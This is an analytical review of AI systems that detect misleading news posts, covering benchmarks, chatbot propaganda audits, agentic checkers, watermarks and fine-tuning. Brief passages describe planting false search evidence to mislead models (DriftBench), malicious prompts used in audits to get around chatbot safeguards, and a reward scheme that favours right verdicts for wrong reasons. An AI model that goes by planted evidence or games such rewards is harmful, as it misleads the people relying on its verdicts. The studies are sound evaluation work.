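The four systems at the top had been trained on other collections and weren't retrained for posts from X. Their near-chance scores are consistent with how detectors have done on unfamiliar collections elsewhere, but don't show how a detector trained on similar posts would do. XFacta's own system had an advantage because its designers chose its settings using posts from the same collection. However, it also did well on 1,200 newer items from the fact-checking site Snopes, with 89.2% accuracy.

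LEMMA is the more informative comparison because it also uses GPT-4o and searches the web. It caught almost the same share of fakes as XFacta's system, but it wrongly flagged 36% of the real posts, compared with 13% for XFacta's system. The gain therefore came from better evidence, or better use of it, on real posts.

### Missing evidence and planted evidence

A reverse image search can find only pictures that someone has already put online. In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a generated variant replaces a picture that a search could have found. Their benchmark, DriftBench, has 16,000 items made from 4,000 pairs of news pictures and captions. Half of the original pairs are real, and the other half combine a picture from one report with a caption from another. The researchers used GPT-4o to reword or falsify captions and the FLUX.1 image generators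 to make new pictures.

They tested three general models and three systems built for the task, all with evidence from the web. Rewording the captions made little difference, but new pictures did much more harm. In the test that kept the captions and replaced the pictures, F1 fell by an average of 14.8 points. The d′ values here follow from the published rates:

| System | Real items accepted | Fakes caught | d′ |
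| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 35.7% | 91.1% → 93.1% | 2.0 → 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.2% → 53.5% | 87.5% → 91.4% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 91.1% → 62.7% | 56.3% → 64.7% | 1.5 → 0.7 |
| CMIE | 93.6% → 72.8% | 88.2% → 72.1% | 2.7 → 1.2 |
| SNIFFER | 93.2% → 76.0% | 76.2% → 71.1% | 2.2 → 1.3 |
| LEMMA | 92.8% → 83.1% | 66.5% → 54.7% | 1.9 → 1.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the new pictures biased the systems towards "fake". This is true of the three general models, which flagged more of both the real and the fake items. The three purpose-built systems did worse on both real and fake items, so the pictures mainly made them less able to tell the two apart.

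Part of the general models' apparent failure comes from the labels. DriftBench counts a true caption with a generated picture as real news, although many readers would object to a newspaper that printed an invented photograph. Three students checked a sample and agreed that nearly all of the new versions kept the original meaning. But one printed example, from a story about Prince Harry in Afghanistan, replaces a picture of a man in military clothing with one of a soldier operating an Apache helicopter. GPT-4o-mini classified this as a mismatch, which seems reasonable.

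The researchers then planted false evidence among the search results. If an item was fake, the planted text supported it, and if it was real, the text contradicted it. Accuracy fell for all six systems:

| System | Ordinary evidence | With planted evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNIFFER | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| CMIE | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.4% | 44.6% |
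| LEMMA | 68.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 63.7% | 37.2% |

Three of the systems did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. CMIE held up better, but LEMMA lost 27 points, more than any other system. LEMMA's result contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that purpose-built systems such as CMIE and LEMMA held up better because they filter their evidence.

In one example, adding a single title to the search results reversed a model's correct judgment. The caption describes the trainer Nicky Henderson with Bobs Worth, the winner of the Cheltenham Gold Cup, but the picture is a generated variant of a photograph from another story. The ordinary search returned titles about horse breeding, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged that someone had invented the connection between text and picture. The researchers then added one title that paraphrased the caption. Claude cited this title as confirmation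 and found no contradiction.

Li and colleagues put the false text directly into the evidence, so they measured how much damage it does once it is there. A real attacker would first have to get it past a search engine's ranking and any filter for unreliable sites. XFacta's filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only one or two points, but that test included no planted evidence.

### Chatbots and state propaganda

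Commercial chatbots run their own searches, and people ask them about rumours directly. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, the company behind the Sora test. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. In mid-July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

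On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it correctly somewhere in the text and reach the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that did only some of this as muddled.

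Meta AI gave a muddled answer about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, using a more lenient standard. A chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the links below them, although Google's did much better than Bing's.

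Searching exposed the chatbots to bad sources as well as good ones. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. The sites may have misled it, or some stories may have had little reliable coverage for any chatbot to find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

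NPR's test had no true stories, just as the Sora test had no real videos. NPR's test therefore could not have detected a chatbot mistaking a true story for a false one, as ChatGPT did when it denied Maduro's capture. Its questions also contained no pictures or videos.

### Before and after a fact check

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing an article on it. This was a harder test because there was often no fact check for a search to find. The reporters asked again once the article was online.

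In five months, the charity recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication and six after. Of the first 33, 27 concerned pictures or videos. In 14 of these, at least one chatbot accepted a generated, edited or otherwise fake picture or video as real. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. In most of the rest, a chatbot attributed footage to the wrong place or event. Grok, for instance, was asked about footage of a blaze beside Glasgow's Central Station and said that it showed Tel Aviv under attack by Iranian missiles. Chatbots rarely made the opposite error, though Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.

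Chatbots often corrected their mistakes after Full Fact published its fact checks. All those that had accepted the Ryanair picture did so, and in several other cases chatbots cited Full Fact's article. Search worked as it should in these cases, but a correct verdict can depend on someone else having done the checking. Even after publication, Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated, and two older Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as one from the Artemis II mission.

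Full Fact doesn't report how many answers it collected, so the 39 errors it found could mean a high or low failure rate. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the interface for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the pictures themselves. Using links could matter a lot, because a model that can't open a link has to guess what it shows. Asked about a generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it showed the back of a bus, and ChatGPT said it showed a car boot sale. It seems more likely that the models never saw the picture than that they saw it and believed it was real.

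Google said that some of the models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the articles were already online, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have responded on the day a fake appeared.

### Why the audits give different pictures

NewsGuard's regular audits sound much more alarming than NPR's article, but the figures are similar. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that 11 chatbots debunked false claims 75% of the time, repeated them 20% of the time and gave no answer 5% of the time. The chatbots in NPR's test a year later debunked false claims about as often. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.

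The audits use harder questions than NPR did. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), they include neutral questions, leading questions and malicious ones meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A chatbot with weak safeguards may comply with a malicious prompt even if it doesn't believe the claim, so these answers are poor evidence of whether it can judge what is true.

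Each audit also covers only ten claims, so the results are noisy. The combined rate of false claims and refusals was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. Scores for individual chatbots are even noisier. In the August audit, Claude gave false answers 10% of the time and Inflection's Pi 57%, the lowest and highest rates, according to Euronews (2025). Each chatbot is tested on the ten claims in three styles, which makes 30 answers, so Claude's 10% is three answers.

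In the most quoted result, NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) found that the share of chatbot answers containing a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, a year in which many chatbots gained web search. The Decoder reported that Perplexity debunked every claim in the first audit but repeated almost half of those in the second. NewsGuard links the rise to live web search and to companies' efforts to make chatbots more responsive.

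The second change explains a good part of the increase. In August 2024, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time, and a year later they answered everything. Among the questions they answered, the share with false claims rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than in the headline figures. Search may account for some of this smaller increase, but the chatbots may also have been declining the harder questions in 2024, and the models had changed. The share of all questions that got a correct debunking also rose, from 51% to 65%.

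A newer NewsGuard audit checked the sources chatbots cited instead of the claims they made. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers about American elections, and 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer said a site was partisan. An answer can cite such a site and still be accurate, so the 48.2% figure measures exposure to doubtful sources, not error. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings for news sites, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

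None of these audits shows how chatbots handle true news, but Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) does. Over 14 days in February 2026, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and their colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC reports published the same day. The best three answered 94% to 96% correctly. The researchers attributed 39% of the 1,497 wrong answers to the chatbot not finding a relevant page, and 33% to its relying on a page about something similar. When a chatbot did find the right page, it almost always answered correctly. These models, unlike Qwen-VL-7B, had more trouble finding evidence than using it.

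In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the chatbots did far worse when a question contained a small false detail, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. Four of them scored between 88% and 96% on questions without false details. When a false detail was added, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

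A model could point out a false detail and still answer the question incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 pointed out 59% but had the best score, because its searches often found the correct facts even when it had not detected the false detail in the question.

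## Do separate checking steps, forensic detectors and provenance marks help?

These additions leave the model unchanged, and each helps with only part of the problem. Splitting a check into steps makes models much better at naming what is wrong with a post, but hardly better at telling misleading posts from real ones. When researchers gave a fact-checking system the output of a weak forensic detector, its scores fell. A provenance mark (a watermark or signed record of where a file came from) is good evidence when a checker finds one, but a missing mark means little, and social networks often remove or ignore the marks.

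### One question at a time

Liu and colleagues, who built MMFakeBench, also designed MMD-Agent, a three-step procedure. The model first checks the text by looking up the main names on Wikipedia and considering whether the claim fits the facts. It then checks whether the picture shows something false, and finally whether the text and picture agree. At each step it writes out its reasoning before deciding.

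MMD-Agent raised GPT-4V's macro-F1 over the four labels from 48.8 to 61.5 on the test set. On the validation set, it raised LLaVA-34B's score from 25.7 to 49.9, close to the 51.0 that GPT-4V reached with a single prompt.

These scores reward a model for naming the right source of the falsehood. When the three misleading labels count as one, the gains on the validation set are much smaller. GPT-4V rose from 72.3 to 74.0 and LLaVA-34B from 62.9 to 67.2. The published scores are enough to work out roughly what changed for LLaVA-34B:

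| LLaVA-34B | Misleading posts flagged | Real posts passed | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single prompt | 54% | 86% | 1.2 | +0.5 |
| MMD-Agent | 89% | 43% | 1.0 | −0.7 |

The checking steps replaced the model's bias towards answering "real" with a stronger bias towards answering "fake", and the model became no better at telling the two apart. Its score still rose because most of the benchmark's posts are misleading, which isn't true of an ordinary feed.

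The shift probably happens because a real post has to pass every step, so false alarms add up. If each of the three steps wrongly flagged a quarter of the real posts that reached it, only 0.75³, or 42%, would pass.

Liu and colleagues also added the parts one at a time. Splitting the task alone, without written reasoning or Wikipedia, lowered LLaVA-34B's F1 on real posts from 58.5 to 45.8 but raised it on false images from 0 to 32.5. Adding reasoning about the picture raised the false-image score to 61.7. The model could apparently recognise many false pictures, but it never correctly chose the false-image label when it had to consider everything at once. False text remained the hardest category, with an F1 of 18.0 without Wikipedia and 37.6 with it.

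### Five attempts and a critic

*Agentic Mixed-Source Multi-Modal Misinformation Detection with Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentM3D, a system that keeps the three steps but lets the model attempt each one several times. Each step has its own agent, meaning a model with its own instructions and tools. The text agent receives material from Wikipedia, and the other two receive a written description of the picture.

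A planning agent first decides whether a post is hard enough to justify extra computation. If it is, each agent produces five answers with reasons, and a general-purpose reward model scores them. The text and image agents also have critics, which rate from 0 to 1 how convincing each answer is. The text critic uses a small language model to check logic, and the image critic uses a forgery detector. The system adds the two scores and keeps the answer with the highest total.

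Jiang and colleagues tested AgentM3D on 1,000 posts from MMFakeBench and on "Combined", a set of 900 posts from three other collections. These are the accuracies over four labels with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model:

| Method | MMFakeBench | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single prompt | 46.9% | 33.6% |
| Single prompt, best of five | 45.7% | 33.6% |
| MMD-Agent | 59.4% | 43.3% |
| MMD-Agent, best of five | 60.1% | 42.3% |
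| AgentM3D | 62.0% | 48.1% |

With a single prompt, the model did no better on Combined than always answering "real", which would score 33.3%. Most of the improvement came from splitting the task, which MMD-Agent already did. Extra attempts made almost no difference without critics to choose between them.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time. Accuracy fell without the critics, especially on Combined. Removing the planning agent mainly made the system slower, although the agent already sent 69% of the MMFakeBench posts and 77% of the others for extra work. Adding a third critic, for the agreement step, made the results slightly worse.

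Another part, a stopping rule, is harder to assess. It ranks the five answers and stops once the best one leads the next few by a set margin. As the paper describes it, the rule can't affect the verdict, because the system scores all five answers first and always picks the top-ranked one. But Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy changed with the margin, so their program presumably works differently from the description.

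AgentM3D's lead over MMD-Agent on MMFakeBench is small and could be partly chance, but its lead on Combined is more convincing. All the published scores are for four labels, so they don't show whether AgentM3D is better at separating real posts from misleading ones or only better at naming the kind of falsehood, as MMD-Agent mostly was.

### One post through the chain

Suppose someone gives AgentM3D the photograph of flooded Brisbane captioned as Cotabato City. The text agent looks up the city and the typhoon, finds nothing that contradicts the caption and passes it. The image agent passes the picture because it is a genuine photograph. The last agent compares the caption with a description of the picture, such as "houses in deep floodwater", and finds a match.

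The post gets through because no agent looks for earlier copies of the picture, even though none has made an obvious mistake. Running each step five times would not help, because every run would lack the same information.

The chain can also fail by finding a fault that isn't there, because it stops as soon as one agent reports a fault. If Wikipedia had nothing yet about a storm only hours old, the text agent might reject the caption as unsupported. The system would then label the post as false text without examining the picture. "Misleading" would be the right verdict for the wrong reason. A genuine photograph of flooding in Cotabato would get the same verdict, and no later agent could overturn it. Wrongly passing a post is less final, since a later agent can still find the fault.

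### A detector's verdict as evidence

AgentM3D uses its forgery detector only to help rate answers. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding a detector's verdict to the evidence.

Their fact-checking system tries different sequences of tools, such as web search and image analysis. It gives each sequence two scores between 0 and 1. One measures the quality of the search, including whether it used a variety of tools. The other is a language model's estimate of how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. The search ends when the product of the two scores passes a threshold. Two agents then debate the evidence, one sceptical of the claim and one supporting it, and a third model gives the verdict.

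In the combined version, a forensic detector's label and confidence join the evidence at the start. The researchers ran both versions, and five image detectors on their own, on MMFakeBench and on DGM4, the collection of edited news photographs and captions:

| System | MMFakeBench accuracy | MMFakeBench F1 | DGM4 accuracy | DGM4 F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five detectors alone | 26–79% | 0.25–0.53 | 45–51% | 0.33–0.49 |
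| Fact-checking with a detector | 76% | 0.74 | 51% | 0.51 |
| Fact-checking without it | 82% | 0.81 | 55% | 0.55 |

On MMFakeBench, the detector's output made the system worse at telling false posts from true ones. The system missed more false posts and rejected more true ones.

In one example, a swapped face looked natural, and the detector confidently labelled the picture real. The system then stopped examining the picture early. The text was accurate, so it raised no suspicion. Both debating agents cited the detector, and the final verdict was "real". The stopping rule makes this kind of error more likely, because one confident but wrong result can raise the evidence score enough to end the search.

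The detectors' own scores on MMFakeBench are hard to interpret. The best detector, FatFormer, has an accuracy of 79% and an average recall over the two classes of 53%. But 70% of the posts in the published benchmark are misleading, and with that mix, a detector with 53% average recall can be at most about 72% accurate. The researchers may have scored the detectors on whether the image was fake, or used a different mix of posts.

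The comparison with and without a detector is probably sounder, but it tested only poor detectors. All five had an average recall between 49% and 53% on MMFakeBench, where guessing gives 50%, so they gave the system almost no useful information, along with a confidence score. A commercial detector such as Neural Defend, which caught nearly all the fakes on VendorBench-100, might have helped. AgentM3D's critics did raise accuracy, but Jiang and colleagues removed both at once, so the whole gain may have come from the text critic.

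### Why a real picture proves so little

Authenticity is weak evidence of truth, so even a perfect forensic detector would be of limited help. It would pass the Brisbane photograph and flag a generated illustration that a newspaper printed beside an accurate report.

To illustrate how much a detector could help, suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all posts are false, and that 80% of the false posts and 95% of the true ones use authentic pictures. If a perfect detector finds that a picture is authentic, the odds that the post is false are multiplied by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, so the probability falls only from 50% to 46%. If it finds that the picture is generated, the odds are multiplied by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and the probability rises to 80%.

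A finding of "fake" would therefore be a useful reason to look further, while a finding of "authentic" should hardly change the verdict. In the face-swap case, however, the fact-checking system treated a finding of "real" as a reason to stop looking.

### Watermarks and signed records

A provenance mark records where a picture came from, which a forensic detector can only infer, but the mark is there only if the maker of the file added it.

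SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, changes the pixels of an image or video, or the frequencies of a sound recording, in ways that people can't perceive but matching software can detect. Because the mark is in the content itself, it can survive a screenshot.

Content Credentials are a record attached to a file, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The record can list the tool that made the file, the date and any later edits. The company behind the tool signs the record cryptographically, and each later editor is supposed to update and sign it. If someone changes the file without doing so, the record fails verification. A record can hold far more detail than a watermark but is easier to remove. OpenAI puts both in supported images from ChatGPT.

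SynthID seems to raise few false alarms. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tests detection after 30 changes to an image, such as added noise or overlays. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that SynthID-O, a variant for outside partners, found 99.72% of the marks under the worst versions of these changes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The next best method found 83.37%. At SynthID-O's rates, if 50 of 1,000 images carried a mark, the detector would find nearly all 50 and wrongly flag about one of the other 950. These are Google's own tests, and they may not cover everything that happens to a picture online.

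A SynthID mark is therefore strong evidence that an AI tool made or edited at least part of a file. But OpenAI warns that a detected mark does not confirm that the content is accurate or in the right context. Someone could also add a mark to a genuine photograph by editing it with an AI tool, perhaps to discredit it.

If a file has no provenance mark, almost any origin is still possible. It may have come from a camera, from a generator that adds no marks, or from a generator whose maker had not yet introduced them. Editing or compression may also have destroyed the mark. Google states in its Gemini help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, that if Gemini finds no SynthID mark, Google AI did not make or edit the file. This claim is too strong, because Google acknowledges on the same page that heavy alteration can make a mark undetectable.

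### Who can read which marks

Gemini recognises SynthID marks only from Google's tools, although other companies now use the same technology. OpenAI's verification page checks only for marks from OpenAI. In October 2026, Google opened a separate website, SynthID Detector, to the public. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that the site reads marks from four companies and will later read Apple's.

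| Checker | SynthID marks | Content Credentials | Files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Google | Version 2.2 or later, from approved products | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI | OpenAI | Images, audio, PDFs |
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | No | Images, video, audio |

Someone who asked Gemini about the generated picture of a ruined Nepalese town would therefore get no help from its OpenAI watermark. Gemini could still identify the source if the picture had kept its Content Credentials. SynthID Detector should find the watermark, but the user would have to know about the website and sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

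Gemini's answers can also mix the result of a scan for a mark with the model's own judgement. For videos, Google says that Gemini scans the sound and pictures for a mark, then uses "its own reasoning" to write the response. If the scan finds nothing, anything else Gemini concludes about authenticity relies on a general model's ordinary judgement.

An automated fact-checking system could call some of these checkers as tools. OpenAI offers its check to developers through an API. SynthID Detector covers more companies, but according to Rijo its terms forbid bulk checking by software.

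### What happens when people repost a file

Social networks can defeat this system even when no one is trying to deceive. In a test recorded in the AI Incident Database, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a digital marker to eight major platforms. All eight removed the marker. Only YouTube added a warning, which viewers could see only if they opened the video's description.

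Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms label AI content. In an audit published in March 2026, its reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. In an earlier, larger audit, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts, or 33%.

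Part of the problem is that platforms don't read every company's records. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest detected OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's, although both follow the same standard.

A missing label doesn't prove that the mark is gone. A platform may leave an invisible watermark in place without checking for it. A user could then still download the picture and find the mark with SynthID Detector. The audits counted labels, so they don't show how often SynthID survives an upload to Instagram or TikTok. Google's laboratory figures suggest that it usually does, but an independent test on the platforms would be better evidence.

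Losing signed records matters more for old photographs with new captions, because a watermark for AI content doesn't help there. Some camera makers and news organisations are adopting C2PA too. If the Brisbane photograph had carried a signed record dated February 2022, anyone could have seen that it was older than the typhoon it supposedly showed. But the record would have had to survive every repost between the Australian user who published the picture and the Facebook users who shared it eight months later.

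## Can further training teach a general model to judge veracity?

Further training can teach a general model to judge veracity, at least for the kinds of falsehood that appear in its training data. In the clearest case, training raised the share of fakes a model caught from 5% to 75%, and the model still accepted about 90% of real posts. The gains are smaller on unfamiliar data, and the models' written explanations often don't give the real reason for a verdict. Researchers tested these systems by asking for a verdict, so the results don't show whether a trained model would check a post unprompted.

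### Three ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example posts, each paired with the answer the developers want. The answer contains a label, such as "real" or "fake", and often an explanation. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of that answer more probable.

Few collections of false posts come with explanations, so developers often generate them with a larger model, the teacher. They give the teacher a post, usually with its correct label, and ask it to explain the label. They then train a smaller model, the student, on these explanations. This process is called distillation. When the teacher is given the label, it can write a convincing explanation for a verdict that it would not have reached itself.

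In reinforcement learning, which VideoVeritas also used, a program scores several of the model's answers to the same post, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Each post needs only a correct label, so the model can develop its own reasoning. But if the score depends only on the verdict, a lucky guess scores as high as a correct answer backed by sound reasoning.

### SNIFFER and MMIDR

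In *SNIFFER*, Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained InstructBLIP, an open general model, to detect real news photographs paired with the wrong captions. They first taught it to name people and places instead of describing "a man" or "a woman". They then fine-tuned it on about 71,000 examples, half of them mismatched. For each mismatched pair, GPT-4 compared the false caption with the photograph's original caption and described the differences.

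These are the results for four versions on 7,264 test pairs, with d′ and c (positive for a lean towards "real") calculated from the published rates:

| Version | Fakes caught | Real pairs accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP, untrained | 4.6% | 90.3% | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| Trained on mismatched pairs | 75.3% | 89.7% | 1.9 | +0.3 |
| Trained, with names of recognised people and things | 83.9% | 91.3% | 2.3 | +0.2 |
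| Untrained, with text from a reverse image search | 92.9% | 76.0% | 2.2 | −0.4 |

Training removed most of the model's bias towards answering "real". It also made the model far better at telling the two classes apart, which a more suspicious prompt could not have done. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to give a verdict at all, because the untrained model sometimes just paraphrased the caption. The untrained model could tell the classes apart about as well when it had search, so training is not the only way to fix this weakness.

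Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used distillation to train two small open models in *MMIDR*. They gave GPT-3.5 posts with their correct labels (rumour, not a rumour or unverified), had it explain each label, and trained the small models on its explanations. GPT-3.5 itself labelled only 49% of the test posts correctly, but the small models reached about 94%.

Students trained on labels alone did slightly better, at about 96%, so the explanations were not responsible for that success. Removing the search results as well barely changed accuracy, which was 95.6% for one student and 94.2% for the other. Models that can label posts this accurately without evidence have probably learned patterns specific to the collection.

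### TRUST-VL

SNIFFER learned to detect one kind of falsehood, but in *TRUST-VL*, Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on false text, altered or generated images, and out-of-context images. They built it from LLaVA-1.5's 13-billion-parameter language model and CLIP image encoder.

The training had three stages. The researchers first used 1.2 million captioned pictures, about half of them from the news, to train the component that connects the encoder to the language model. They then trained that component and the language model on 665,000 synthetic conversations. Finally, they trained the whole model on 198,000 worked examples of fact-checking, which GPT-4o had written. When GPT-4o's conclusion did not match the correct label, the researchers added hints to the prompt until it did.

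Each worked example answers a series of questions. It always starts by listing the facts in the text and describing the picture, but the later questions depend on the kind of falsehood. For false text, they cover tone, stance and whether evidence supports the claim. For altered pictures, they cover visual flaws. For out-of-context pictures, they cover whether the picture, caption and evidence agree. The example ends with a verdict of "Real" or "Fake".

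Yan and colleagues also added a module that lets the question influence what the model extracts from the image. It contains 32 trainable vectors, which are first combined with information from the question and then use attention to collect relevant details from the image. The model can therefore extract different details for a question about edited faces than for one about the caption. Without this module, accuracy on edited faces fell from 88.5% to 72.8%.

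These are the accuracies on four collections that supplied some of TRUST-VL's training data:

| System | MMFakeBench | Factify2 | DGM4 faces | NewsCLIPpings | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRUST-VL | 87.3% | 99.5% | 88.5% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| o1 | 83.9% | 96.9% | 50.1% | 86.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.1% | 88.4% | 57.1% | 86.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.0% | 89.4% | 48.1% | 70.9% | 68.9% |
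| LRQ-FACT | 71.3% | 86.6% | 41.8% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| SNIFFER | 51.4% | 61.0% | 47.2% | 88.9% | 62.1% |
| MMD-Agent | 69.1% | 71.0% | 48.3% | 53.1% | 60.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 62.6% | 79.6% | 46.4% | 45.9% | 58.6% |

And these are the accuracies on three collections that it had not trained on, with 400 items from each:

| System | Mocheg (false text) | Fakeddit-M (edited pictures) | VERITE (out of context) | Average |
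| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRUST-VL | 82.8% | 82.5% | 73.8% | 79.7% |
| o1 | 81.5% | 73.3% | 71.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 77.0% | 73.5% | 67.5% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.3% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| LRQ-FACT | 66.3% | 67.3% | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.5% | 68.0% | 52.8% | 62.4% |
| SNIFFER | 53.8% | 53.5% | 72.5% | 59.9% |
| MMD-Agent | 54.3% | 42.3% | 54.8% | 50.4% |

TRUST-VL scored 33 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on the familiar collections and 17 points higher on the unfamiliar ones. About half of the improvement therefore carried over, which is more than for many specialised detectors. SNIFFER's results show why training on several kinds of falsehood helps. It did well on out-of-context pictures from an unfamiliar source, but its accuracy was close to chance on most other falsehoods.

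TRUST-VL's lead over the best general models is less secure. On familiar data, it leads o1 by an average of 12 points, but most of that comes from items with edited faces. On Mocheg and VERITE, it beat the next-best system by only 1.25 points, or five items out of 400, which could easily be chance. Mocheg is also partly familiar, since it shares a source, PolitiFact, with Factify2. The lead on Fakeddit-M is larger, but many of its "fakes" are harmless picture edits.

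The two step-by-step systems in the tables, MMD-Agent and LRQ-FACT, ran on LLaVA-1.5, so their low scores partly reflect a weak model. With GPT-4o, MMD-Agent improved on all four familiar collections but still did worse than GPT-4o alone.

Yan and colleagues don't report accuracy on real and fake items separately. For MMFakeBench, the known mix of posts and the two published scores (accuracy and macro-F1) are enough to work it out:

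| Model | Misleading posts caught | Real posts accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56% | 79% | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| o1 | 81% | 91% | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| TRUST-VL | 88% | 86% | 2.2 | −0.1 |

TRUST-VL classified both real and misleading posts more accurately than LLaVA-1.5 did. But it was no better than o1 at telling the two apart. It scored higher than o1 because it labeled more posts as misleading, and 70% of the posts in the test were misleading.

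TRUST-VL's accuracy on real and fake items differed by at most about six points on NewsCLIPpings. The gap widened on other datasets, to about 20 points on Mocheg, 26 on Fakeddit-M and 15 on VERITE, though the published scores don't show which class it handled better. Anyone using such a model on new material would probably have to adjust its threshold for calling an item fake.

Explanations helped TRUST-VL but not MMIDR. A version of TRUST-VL trained on labels alone was 4 to 12 points less accurate on the familiar collections. TRUST-VL's step-by-step questions may be better training material than the free-form explanations MMIDR got from GPT-3.5. The questions may also give the model a hint, because they seem to depend on which kind of falsehood the test contains. A user who finds a suspicious post usually doesn't know which kind to look for.

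The researchers also tested the model on NewsCLIPpings with irrelevant material in place of the retrieved evidence. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 82.0% when they replaced all of it, so most of the model's ability on this collection did not depend on the search results. Irrelevant pages are a milder problem than false evidence planted to mislead, as in DriftBench.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-R1*, trained a Qwen2.5-VL model in three stages to judge news videos. They first fine-tuned it on 85,000 chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a text model that worked from written descriptions of the videos. They kept only chains that reached the right verdict and identified the false detail, such as a swapped name. They then trained the model on 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning.

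The reward for each answer depends on whether the video is real or fake:

Real video: R = 0.8V + 0.1F + 0.1W

Fake video: R = 0.7V + 0.1F + 0.1W + 0.1E

V is 1 if the verdict is right, F is 1 if the answer follows the required format, and W is 1 if the reasoning contains words such as "First" or "However". E is 1 if another model finds that the reasoning identifies the false detail. Each of these is otherwise 0. The program then compares each answer with the others for the same video:

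advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes five well-formed answers about a fake video. One gives the right verdict and correctly identifies the false detail, and scores 1.0. Two give the right verdict for the wrong reason and score 0.9 each. The other two call the video real and score 0.2 each. The average is 0.64 and the standard deviation is about 0.36, so the advantages are about 1.0, 0.7 and −1.2, respectively. Training therefore strongly encourages answers that give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Identifying the false detail matters more once all five verdicts are right, because the answers then differ only in that respect.

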